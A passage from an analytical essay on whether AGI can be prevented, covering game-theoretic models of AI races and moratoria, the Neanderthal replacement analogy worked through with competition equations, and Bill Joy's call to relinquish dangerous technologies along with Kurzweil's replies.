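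In the simplest case, the teams are so hostile that a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to them, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Extra caution benefits a team only if it wins, which happens one time in n, but it slows the team by the same amount however many rivals there are. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

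If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the leading team can be only as cautious as the size of its lead allows. If it took more precautions, the second team could cut its own and overtake it. With two teams, the average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The paper calls this result surprising, and most people would expect rivals to behave better if they knew more about each other.

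This result is compatible with the assurance game, where information about the other side makes restraint possible, because the two involve different kinds of information. States that want to hold back need to know whether the other is building, while states that are already racing do more harm if they know exactly how close the race is. Inspections would help with both problems if they confirmed that the other side had no project without revealing how good its researchers were. The model doesn't cover whether anyone can avoid a race, since its teams have no option of not building. It does imply that a race would raise p, which makes mutual restraint more valuable to everyone but doesn't make it easier to trust a rival.

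### A model of a moratorium from 2026

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Two of the co-authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, one state may be ahead of the other. Pausing makes a state slower but safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. The crucial quantity is C, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence divided by the benefit of winning safely, so a C of 2 means the harm is twice as large as the benefit.

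Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. If C is high enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it is low, both race. In between there may be an assurance game, or else a situation in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake. Putting two equally capable states into their formulas gives these thresholds:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state should pause even if its rival races if C is above |
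|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who would win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction. A government would have no reason to break a mutual pause if it considered that outcome even twice as bad as victory would be good. The thresholds depend on the assumed risk and on any gap between the states. If racing carried a risk of 5% instead of 15%, the 1.6 in the top row would become 2.9. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and its rival doesn't. American officials who worry that China would exploit a pause are worrying about this case.

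A more basic limitation is that the model's results support delaying AGI much better than preventing it. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, safely. The "moratorium" is a slow, careful route to superintelligence, and each state accepts it partly because it may still get the prize. Giving up superintelligence permanently would remove that incentive.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do serious harm. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence that people are more worried, but only weak evidence that any government now values safety above winning. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. They also acknowledge that their model has only two players, who move only once, and that it treats each country as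 a single person, although a president facing an election in four years may not want what is best for the country over forty years. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

Another 2026 model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, includes the returns states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI, as well as their beliefs about AGI's costs and arrival date. According to Roussel and colleagues, it combines the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game in one framework. Including the early returns is an improvement because they make Vinge's argument plausible. A state that would never take the last step to AGI may still want the profits from all the earlier steps, and it may not know which step is the last.

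### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant both assumptions and argue that they make a race disastrous for the country that starts it.

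If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. But rivals who didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. And if the rivals had a good chance of winning, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. The United States would also gain little by being first if China could steal the results, while China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them.

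They make a similar argument about control. A system strong enough to defeat every army on Earth would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It could gain such a lead only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, and that could easily end the liberal democracy the race was meant to defend.

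Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine. This threshold is very low because they chose such a high value for mutual restraint. They say their conclusion would hold even with a much milder preference for restraint. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the milder the preference, the more trust the two states would need.

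Their own example shows how the trust can fail. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, even though it believes this puts humanity at risk. But if an agreement with good enough verification brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, the same selfish government would hold back.

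I find the internal critique convincing against people who want to race for military supremacy. It is less convincing against ordinary commercial competition, so it offers less support for preventing AGI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, without needing to be first, and that if the gains come gradually, rivals can keep up. States would then have less reason to go to war over AGI, but also less reason to give it up. They could be in an assurance game over superintelligence and still be in a prisoner's dilemma over the AGI that leads to it.

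### Whether the United States and China are racing

This argument assumes that the United States and China are both racing to build AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get there first. Katzke and Futerman reported the next month that the idea had not yet had much effect on American military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, goes further and calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a chapter on the subject.

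People who think the race is real can point to Chinese companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, cites a plan by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote the institute's warning that a one-sided pause would give China an enormous advantage. But American companies have similar ambitions, and no one concludes from them that Washington is running a Manhattan Project. Wu's plan is better evidence of a race between companies, which either government could restrain on its own territory, than of a race between the two states. The reports from 2024 are also too old to show what either government wants now.

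Who is right matters because a mistaken belief in a race could produce a real one. In the two-player game with p at 20%, each state holds back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is building below 58%. If hearing often enough that the other is racing raises both sides' estimates to 60%, both will build and both will seem to have been right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also worsen existing tensions and raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war.

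This is a more precise version of Fisher and Severini's worry that belief in inevitability will bring AGI about. Dafoe reports a similar complaint from critics who think that describing AGI as certain robs citizens of their say over it. He answers that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of the obstacles, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. Which side is right depends on how large governments think the risk is. If they put it above 10%, persuading them that their rivals aren't racing could be enough to prevent a race. If they put it at 7%, persuading them of this wouldn't help, because each would build AGI even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Only a higher estimate of the risk or an enforceable treaty would then change what they do.

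## The replacement of the Neanderthals as an analogy for AI

Rivalry between states bears on whether somebody will build AGI. Some writers also consider rivalry between people and AGI itself, and they usually argue from biology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec's example was South America, where, by his account, pouched mammals lived in isolation until a land bridge to North America rose from the sea. Northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems then eliminated almost all of them in a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, where robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

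The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a similar worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people but less intelligent, and their survival now depends mostly on what people do. Russell asks whether humans could stay in charge of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. Aguirre uses the Neanderthals as his comparison instead. In *Keep the Future Human* he warns that AI might replace people as architects of civilisation, and adds, "Ask the neanderthals how that goes."

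Moravec and Aguirre draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Moravec thought robots would eventually succeed humanity. Aguirre wants people to refuse to build what he calls a "successor species", which assumes they can. The fate of the Neanderthals can't support both conclusions, so it matters what it is evidence for.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans, who had evolved in Africa, were back in the Middle East by 55,000 years ago. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin et al., 2018) dates the overlap in Europe to between about 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel et al., 2026) puts its start in that region at around 47,000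 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that a last group of Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until 36,000 years ago. If the Middle East is included, the two populations coexisted for 10,000 to 15,000 years.

The two groups had met before. Other modern humans had entered the Middle East more than 100,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) reports that researchers now believe those lineages died out. The Neanderthals lasted for about another 60,000 years, so whatever advantage modern humans had in the end had not always been enough.

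*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* collects estimates of Europe's Neanderthal population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. Estimates for modern humans in Eurasia range from several thousand to over a million, though Amadei and colleagues see ample evidence that modern humans were the larger group. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) analysed mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother. They found that nearly all late Neanderthals belonged to a single branch, which began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. The Neanderthals who met modern humans in Europe were therefore an unusually uniform population, which had shrunk and then spread out again. Habitat loss doesn't obviously explain their decline, since *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the territory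 that suited them stayed the same size or grew while their numbers fell.

Simulations have misled people about this period before. In 2004 *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* concluded from a simulation that the two populations had hardly interbred, if at all. Six years later the first draft of the Neanderthal genome refuted this. The modern humans who spread across Eurasia carried 2% to 3% Neanderthal ancestry, according to *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, which dated the interbreeding to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, revised the date to between about 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Few modern human genes seem to have passed into the last Neanderthals, at least in northwestern Europe. Bossoms Mesa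 and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly the species' last 12,500 years, and found no sign of recent modern human ancestry.

### How one population excludes another

Ecologists explain many replacements by competitive exclusion, the principle that two populations living on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely unless something stabilises their coexistence. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches (ways of living off an environment). However, *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* points out that competitors can coexist if the food supply and the differences between them allow it.

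The Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition, make this precise:

- Neanderthals: dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂)/K₁]
- modern humans: dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁)/K₂]

N is the size of each population and r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number the land could support if the other population were absent. The competition coefficient b₁₂ measures how much one modern human crowds the Neanderthals, compared with one more Neanderthal. If it is 1.2, ten modern humans crowd the Neanderthals as much as twelve more Neanderthals would.

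Modern humans replace Neanderthals, whatever the starting numbers of each, if two conditions hold. Modern humans must be able to spread into land already full of Neanderthals, which requires b₂₁K₁ to be less than K₂. Once modern humans have filled the land, the remaining Neanderthals must be unable to recover, which requires b₁₂K₂ to be greater than K₁.

Suppose that both carrying capacities are 10,000, and that the competition coefficients are 1.2 for the effect of modern humans on Neanderthals and 0.8 for the effect of Neanderthals on modern humans. When a few modern humans arrive, the 10,000 Neanderthals already there limit their growth only as much as 8,000 modern humans would, so the modern human population can grow. Once it reaches 10,000, it limits the few remaining Neanderthals as much as 12,000 Neanderthals would, which is 2,000 more than the land can support, so the Neanderthals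 die out.

The equations also give the speed of the replacement. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) derives a growth rate, r, of about 0.8% a year from data on living hunter-gatherers. If both populations have this rate, the total stays close to 10,000, and the difference between their growth rates per head is r(0.2N₁ + 0.2N₂)/K, or 0.2 × 0.8% = 0.16% a year. At that pace it takes about 5,750 years to get from 100 modern humans among 10,000 Neanderthals to 100 Neanderthals among 9,900 modern humans. Because the coefficients are invented, the closeness of this figure to the length of the overlap in Europe isn't evidence of anything. Neanderthal numbers never fall by more than 0.16% a year in this example, or about 4% in a generation of 25 years, so the decline would have been almost invisible to the people living through it.

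An advantage in direct competition isn't always decisive. If everything else stays the same and the land can support more Neanderthals, the result changes and eventually reverses:

| Neanderthals' carrying capacity | Modern humans' carrying capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Neanderthals die out |
| 12,250 | 10,000 | 6,250 Neanderthals and 5,000 modern humans coexist |
| 13,000 | 10,000 | Modern humans cannot establish themselves |

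### Rival explanations

The equations describe what would follow from an advantage, but we can't use them to determine whether modern humans had one. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, looked for an advantage in culture. In their model, a population's carrying capacity depends on its culture, and its culture depends on its size, since more people make more inventions. A population can therefore settle into either of two states, large with a rich culture or small with a poor one, and historical accident may determine which.

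A difference in culture can be enough for one population to exclude another, even if the two are equally intelligent. Two equally able populations with competition coefficients of 0.6 would coexist if the land could support 10,000 of either. If the Neanderthals' poorer culture meant that the land could support only 5,000 of them, modern humans would exclude them, because 0.6 × 10,000 is more than 5,000. Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group with a richer culture could displace a larger population, especially if populations grew faster than cultures changed. Marcus Feldman, a co-author, told Stanford News (2016) that the modern humans' advantage need not have come from a genetic change to the brain. But Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists deny that modern humans had the richer culture.

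Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across an ice-age landscape. Abrupt swings in temperature and vegetation mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. He could produce a realistic extinction only by making modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he called the Neanderthals' disappearance the first major extinction that our species caused. The simulation is good evidence against climate as the main cause, but weaker evidence that modern humans were better at exploiting food, because he added that advantage to make the simulation fit, and other models produce the extinction without one.

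*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models the replacement without giving either population an advantage. Europe contains a fixed number of bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes over its territory. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take a vacant territory. The Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because more modern humans can arrive after earlier ones die out, but nobody can replace the last Neanderthal band. With 100 bands, each arriving band that gains a territory has about a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually occupy the whole continent. If 500 such bands each had an independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%.

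Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether this could have happened in the time available, which they took to be 12,000 years. For a population of 5,000 in bands of 50, chance alone would be too slow only if each territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They present the model as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before claiming that modern humans had an advantage. Nobody has ruled it out, but that doesn't make it true. The model works for a wide range of input values partly because those values are so poorly known.

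Vaesen and colleagues went further and left modern humans out of their simulations, to test whether a population as small as the Neanderthals' could have died out by itself. They gave the Neanderthals the birth rates, death rates and genetic weaknesses of modern people. Inbreeding alone was dangerous only to groups of about 50. Allee effects, the difficulties of living at low density, such as finding a mate or enough helpers for a hunt, were much more serious. The model set the share of women who give birth in a year at 0.33N/(N + A), where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. In a population of 1,000, A = 301 reduces the share from 33% to about 25%, or from a birth every three years to one every four. That was enough to cause extinction within 10,000 years in all ten runs, and some living hunter-gatherers have even longer gaps between births. In *Living on the edge*,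 another demographic model, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival rate of the youngest children was enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction within 2,000 years.

These explanations don't easily account for the timing. Neanderthals had lived in small populations for several hundred thousand years, yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive by luck for a long time, and that modern humans may have hastened the extinction just by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. In the newest DNA evidence, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no signs of mating between close relatives and no build-up of harmful mutations over time, so genetic decay is an unlikely cause. They infer that these Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups than those of Siberia,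 which makes a shortage of mates somewhat less likely too.

Amadei and colleagues suggest that the Neanderthals disappeared more through interbreeding with modern humans than by dying out. In their model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal communities and having children there, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost nothing distinctively Neanderthal is left. If this had happened in Belgium and France, the last Neanderthals there should have had plenty of modern human ancestry, but researchers have detected none. The two populations may still have interbred elsewhere and never met in Belgium, where the dates of bone tools suggest they didn't overlap.

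Each of these models shows that a cause could have been sufficient under certain assumptions, which is much easier to establish than that it was the actual cause. The coincidence in time makes it very likely that modern humans had something to do with the extinction. Archaeologists still disagree about whether modern humans were the more capable species, so an analogy that assumes they were goes beyond the evidence.

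### Moravec's rule about superior competitors

Moravec's own example is wrong in several respects. The land bridge to South America rose about three million years ago, and many of the mammals it exposed to competition were not marsupials. Sloths, armadillos and native hoofed animals were placental mammals, like the newcomers. Some of the largest, including giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon*, lived alongside the northern species until around 12,000 years ago, when people were also present. Animals moved in both directions, which is why North America has armadillos and opossums. About a hundred species of opossum still live further south. The southern mammals fared worse overall, but the process took millions of years instead of a few thousand, and it is hard to separate the effects of competition from those of a cooling climate and, at the end, human hunters.

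His general rule is doubtful too. Species with very different abilities often live side by side if they want different things. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch among the monkeys. People could probably exterminate honeybees but look after them because they pollinate crops. But people have also destroyed many species they wanted nothing from, by clearing the forests where they lived. In the equations, the outcome depends on how much room the stronger species takes from the weaker one, and greater ability can increase or reduce that amount.

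### What the Neanderthals could have decided

Even if modern humans were more capable than the Neanderthals and did displace them, this would not show that people can't prevent AGI. The Neanderthals probably couldn't have prevented their displacement, because they did not create modern humans. *Homo sapiens* evolved on another continent, and no decision by Neanderthals could have kept the species from existing. AGI, by contrast, will exist only if people build it. The comparison with gorillas has the same problem, since their ancestors had no control over the evolution of humans.

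In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans eventually take over Europe however rarely they migrate there, but if they never migrate, the Neanderthals keep it. The Neanderthals could not control the rate of migration. The corresponding rate for AGI is how often people try to build it, which people can change. But making attempts rare would not be enough to prevent AGI, for the same reason that a ban with a constant yearly risk of failure eventually fails.

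A defender of inevitability may say that humanity has no more control over its companies and governments than the Neanderthals had over migration. That could be true, but it needs support from the arguments about discovery and competition, and the fate of the Neanderthals adds nothing to them. Stuart Russell's gorillas and Aguirre's Neanderthals are instead about the danger of living with something more capable than oneself. If the comparison persuades governments that this danger is great, they will be more willing to hold back, so the analogy may make prevention more likely even though it sounds fatalistic.

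The Neanderthals also could hardly have known that their species was declining, since their numbers fell by at most 4% in a generation and they had no records or censuses. People today have been discussing their own replacement by machines for decades before it could occur. This awareness does not guarantee control, and AGI might spread far faster than a population of hunter-gatherers, but people need it before they can decide to prevent their replacement.

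### Groups that abstain

A different version of the analogy does bear on prevention. As Dafoe argued, a group that refuses a useful technology may lose out to groups that adopt it. Gilpin and colleagues' model fits this version best because its two populations can have equal brains and differ only in what they have learned. Wakano and colleagues suggest the skill of making bladelets and microliths, which are very small stone tools, as an example. If the skill lets the same land feed more people, a group without it may lose its land to a group with it.

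The equations can be used to calculate how large the benefit must be. Suppose two human groups have carrying capacities of 10,000 and coefficients of 0.8 each. They coexist, with about 5,600 people in each group. If one group adopts a new technology and the other abstains, the abstainers die out if the adopters' carrying capacity rises above 12,500, a gain of only 25%. If the groups relied less on the same resources, and the coefficients were 0.5, the adopters' capacity would have to double. The pressure on abstainers therefore depends on both how useful the technology is and how much the groups rely on the same resources.

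Kolodny and Feldman cite a survey of traditional societies, mostly settled farmers, in which between 2% and 30% of groups were replaced by others in each generation. At the lower rate, a group has an 82% chance of lasting ten generations, and at the higher rate, less than 3%. These rates are high enough for selection to matter over centuries. But groups can lose their land for many reasons, including bad luck, and the figures don't measure how many of the replaced groups had turned down something useful.

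The Neanderthals were also not abstaining from a technology by choice. If they lacked a skill, they had presumably never invented or learned it. Their case is evidence that falling behind can be fatal, but not that groups which deliberately hold back always fall behind. The danger to them also came from outsiders, as it did for Tokugawa Japan, and under a worldwide ban there would be no outsiders.

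The comparison between AGI and stone blades is also weak because a blade has no interests of its own, and AGI might. A skill or tool raises the carrying capacity of the group that has it, while a rival population lowers it. If AGI turned out to be a rival, it would displace both the group that built it and the group that abstained, though perhaps at different times. The argument that abstainers lose is therefore strongest for AI that remains a tool, and Aguirre would let people keep such tools. A country that used AI to design drugs and run factories but refused AGI would be giving up much less than a tribe without blades. How much less is unknown, because it depends on how far AGI would outperform the best permitted tools.

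Modern countries that fall behind technologically usually become relatively poor and easy to coerce, but they seldom disappear. Trade, alliances, nuclear weapons and the custom of respecting borders all make a rival's success less likely to destroy them. An overwhelming military advantage could overcome these protections, and anyone who expects AGI to provide one has a stronger reason to fear not developing it than the Stone Age record offers.

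### Resources, goals, trade and merging

Neanderthals and modern humans hunted many of the same animals. Machines don't eat meat or grain, but both they and people can use electricity, land and raw materials. The equations show that even a small overlap in needs can eliminate one population if the other is large enough. If the Earth could support either 8 billion people or a trillion machines, a trillion machines would leave no room for people even if each took only 0.8% of the room a person needs. This is Moravec's argument about prices in another form. It depends on the number of machines being vast and on nobody reserving anything for people.

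In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec says that people probably have some "breathing room" because the market is not completely free. He says governments could tax the robots' output and use it to support people in great comfort, perhaps for a long while. The Neanderthals had no government that could tax modern humans. This is a considerable concession from someone who expected humans to be superseded, because it makes the outcome depend on politics for as long as people control the government and the government controls the machines. But Moravec is arguing that people could survive alongside AGI, not that they could prevent it.

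Developers also have some influence over their systems' goals, while modern humans inherited theirs from evolution. Every surviving species descends from ancestors that reproduced and competed successfully for food. A machine needn't want territory or offspring, and without those wants it may never compete with humans in the ecological sense. Hendrycks's argument that selection favours influence-seeking systems is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. The analogy with a rival species would largely fail if developers could reliably choose a machine's goals, but if they can't, it becomes more apt as people hand over more decisions to machines.

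Trade is another possible escape from exclusion. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the weaker one can specialise in what it is least bad at. But the gain may not be enough to live on. If a day of human work earned $2 and the machines' demand had pushed the price of a day's food up to $5, people would be better off for trading but would still starve without other income. Vaesen and colleagues mention an economic theory of the Neanderthals' extinction by Horan, Bulte and Shogren, whose title credits trade with saving humanity from "biological exclusion". If trade did help modern humans, it put the Neanderthals at a disadvantage, and machines that traded mainly with one another could do the same to people.

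Some Neanderthals did leave descendants. Amadei and colleagues note that people alive today carry a considerable part of the Neanderthal genome between them, although no individual has much of it. In the book that alarmed Joy, Ray Kurzweil hopes for a better outcome with machines, in which people become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. Joy raised his worry with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis had also said that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

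Interbreeding is a poor guide to whether humans could merge with machines. Two closely related populations could have children together without understanding how, whereas someone would have to work out how to join a brain to a machine. Merging also would not prevent AGI, and may well require it. Early Eurasians had only 2% to 3% Neanderthal ancestry, which shows that absorption can preserve very little of the smaller population. Whether a gradual merger would preserve more of humanity than that depends on its design, whereas the Neanderthals had no opportunity to influence how they were absorbed.

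### The view that replacement would be acceptable

Some people, Moravec among them, think of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Parents don't consider it a disaster when their children outlive and surpass them, and on this view what matters is that knowledge, art and happiness continue, whatever kind of being has them. Insisting that the future belong to creatures with human DNA looks like favouritism towards one's own species. This is a serious position, and modern humans rarely regret that they replaced the Neanderthals in Europe. But it assumes that the machines would have experiences worth having, and the philosopher John Searle denied that robots could be conscious at all. Even a worthy successor might replace people in a way that was terrible for them, and they could reasonably object.

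The view also affects whether prevention is possible. Fear of extinction can sustain a ban without much enforcement, but it does not deter a capable engineer who would welcome the successors, so governments would have to stop that engineer by other means.

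## Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies, and the replies

In 1863, long before there were computers, the English writer Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. He argued that by keeping the machines that served them best, people did for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler expected machines to succeed humanity and to treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since the machines would still need someone to build and repair them. If destroying them all was impossible, he wrote, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

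Butler was at least half joking, but his last step implies that people can give machines up only before they come to depend on them. Joy took the same worry seriously when he read it in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski thought people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would be suicide.

Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which grew out of the letter, imagines a country that has carried out a version of the plan. A scholar there persuades his fellow citizens that machines will supplant them. He fears how quickly machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. Civil war halves the population, and to win, the opponents of machines have to use the most advanced weapons available and invent new ones. They then wreck the more complicated machines and burn the books on mechanics, sparing anything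 in use for more than 271 years, a cut-off they reach by haggling. Three centuries later, antiquarians work out from the fragments what the machines did, but nobody considers building them again. A novel isn't evidence of what would happen, but Butler saw that the enforcers of a ban may need the technology they forbid, and that a ban can survive the recovery of the knowledge if people no longer want the machines.

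### Joy's argument

Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was an unlikely person to call for less technology. In his October 1999 talk *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he thought people might create machines more intelligent than themselves "within the next century". By April 2000, when his essay appeared in Wired, he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

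In the essay Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology (engineering with individual atoms and molecules) and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Those weapons had required rare materials, secret information or large plants, and governments had developed most of them. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and companies were developing them for profit. Worst of all, in his view, they could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine could multiply after a single release.

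The risk of a disaster depends heavily on how many people could cause one. If ten governments could, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If a million individuals could, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 63%. Joy's case for giving up a technology is therefore stronger when the technology is easier to get. But giving it up is also harder then, because a ban would have to stop all million people.

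Joy considered defences and rejected them. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a local missile defence might let through only a few percent of missiles but called a shield for a whole nation nonsense. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields in general would arrive too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against.

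The comparison with missiles is weaker than it looks. Suppose replicators double every hour. A single strike that destroys 97% of them delays them by only about five hours, because five doublings bring the remaining 3% back to 96% of the original number. But a defence that destroys more than half of them every hour will eventually eliminate them, even though it misses many each time. Joy's objection about timing is stronger, because a continuous defence has to exist before the replicators do.

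Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies he considered too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He never listed which kinds, but he can't have meant all of genetic engineering, because he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good.

Joy admitted that verification would be difficult, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945 this was fairly easy, since military and civilian uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and radioactivity was simple to measure. Neither was true of the new technologies. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal more of their secrets, presumably in return for new protection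 of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The 1972 convention on biological weapons was a poor model for this plan because it has no inspectorate.

Joy considered biological weapons a "shining example" of relinquishment because the United States had given them up without waiting for anyone else. By his account, the Americans realised that these weapons were very hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would mostly help terrorists and hostile states. The 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons then made the renunciation international. The American reasoning doesn't require trust in anyone, and it would apply to AGI if rivals could easily steal a finished system. But hardly any company's profits depended on biological weapons, whereas Joy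 stressed that the new technologies would be lucrative and thought this was one reason they would be so hard to control.

### Whether a ban would make things worse

Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but disagreed about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means abandoning particular dangerous things within a field, but opposed abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He thought that giving up a whole field would deny treatments to millions of sick people and be economic suicide for any country that tried it. He also expected it to fail, because nanotechnology is the result of countless separate efforts to make things smaller. Work would continue underground, he argued, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

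The lost benefits are a strong objection to giving up whole fields, but the objection weakens as the ban narrows. The objection that a ban is economic suicide applies only to a country that abstains alone, since no country would fall behind under a worldwide ban. How much research could continue in secret depends on what it requires. A biologist might hide a small laboratory, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would be very hard to hide. Researchers in hiding would also lose most of their funding and colleagues, so a ban could slow them considerably without stopping them all.

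In a later book Kurzweil added that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress in all these fields. His claim is plausible for a ban on the pursuit of knowledge, which would have to cover anyone with a computer or a few chemicals, but much less plausible for a rule that applies to a few large facilities. Kurzweil's own alternative also involved some intrusion, since it included computer-assisted police surveillance.

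He gave two examples of narrow relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, proposed that engineers not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating machine must get its instructions from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop it from replicating. Such rules could prevent many accidents, but they offer little protection against someone who deliberately ignores them.

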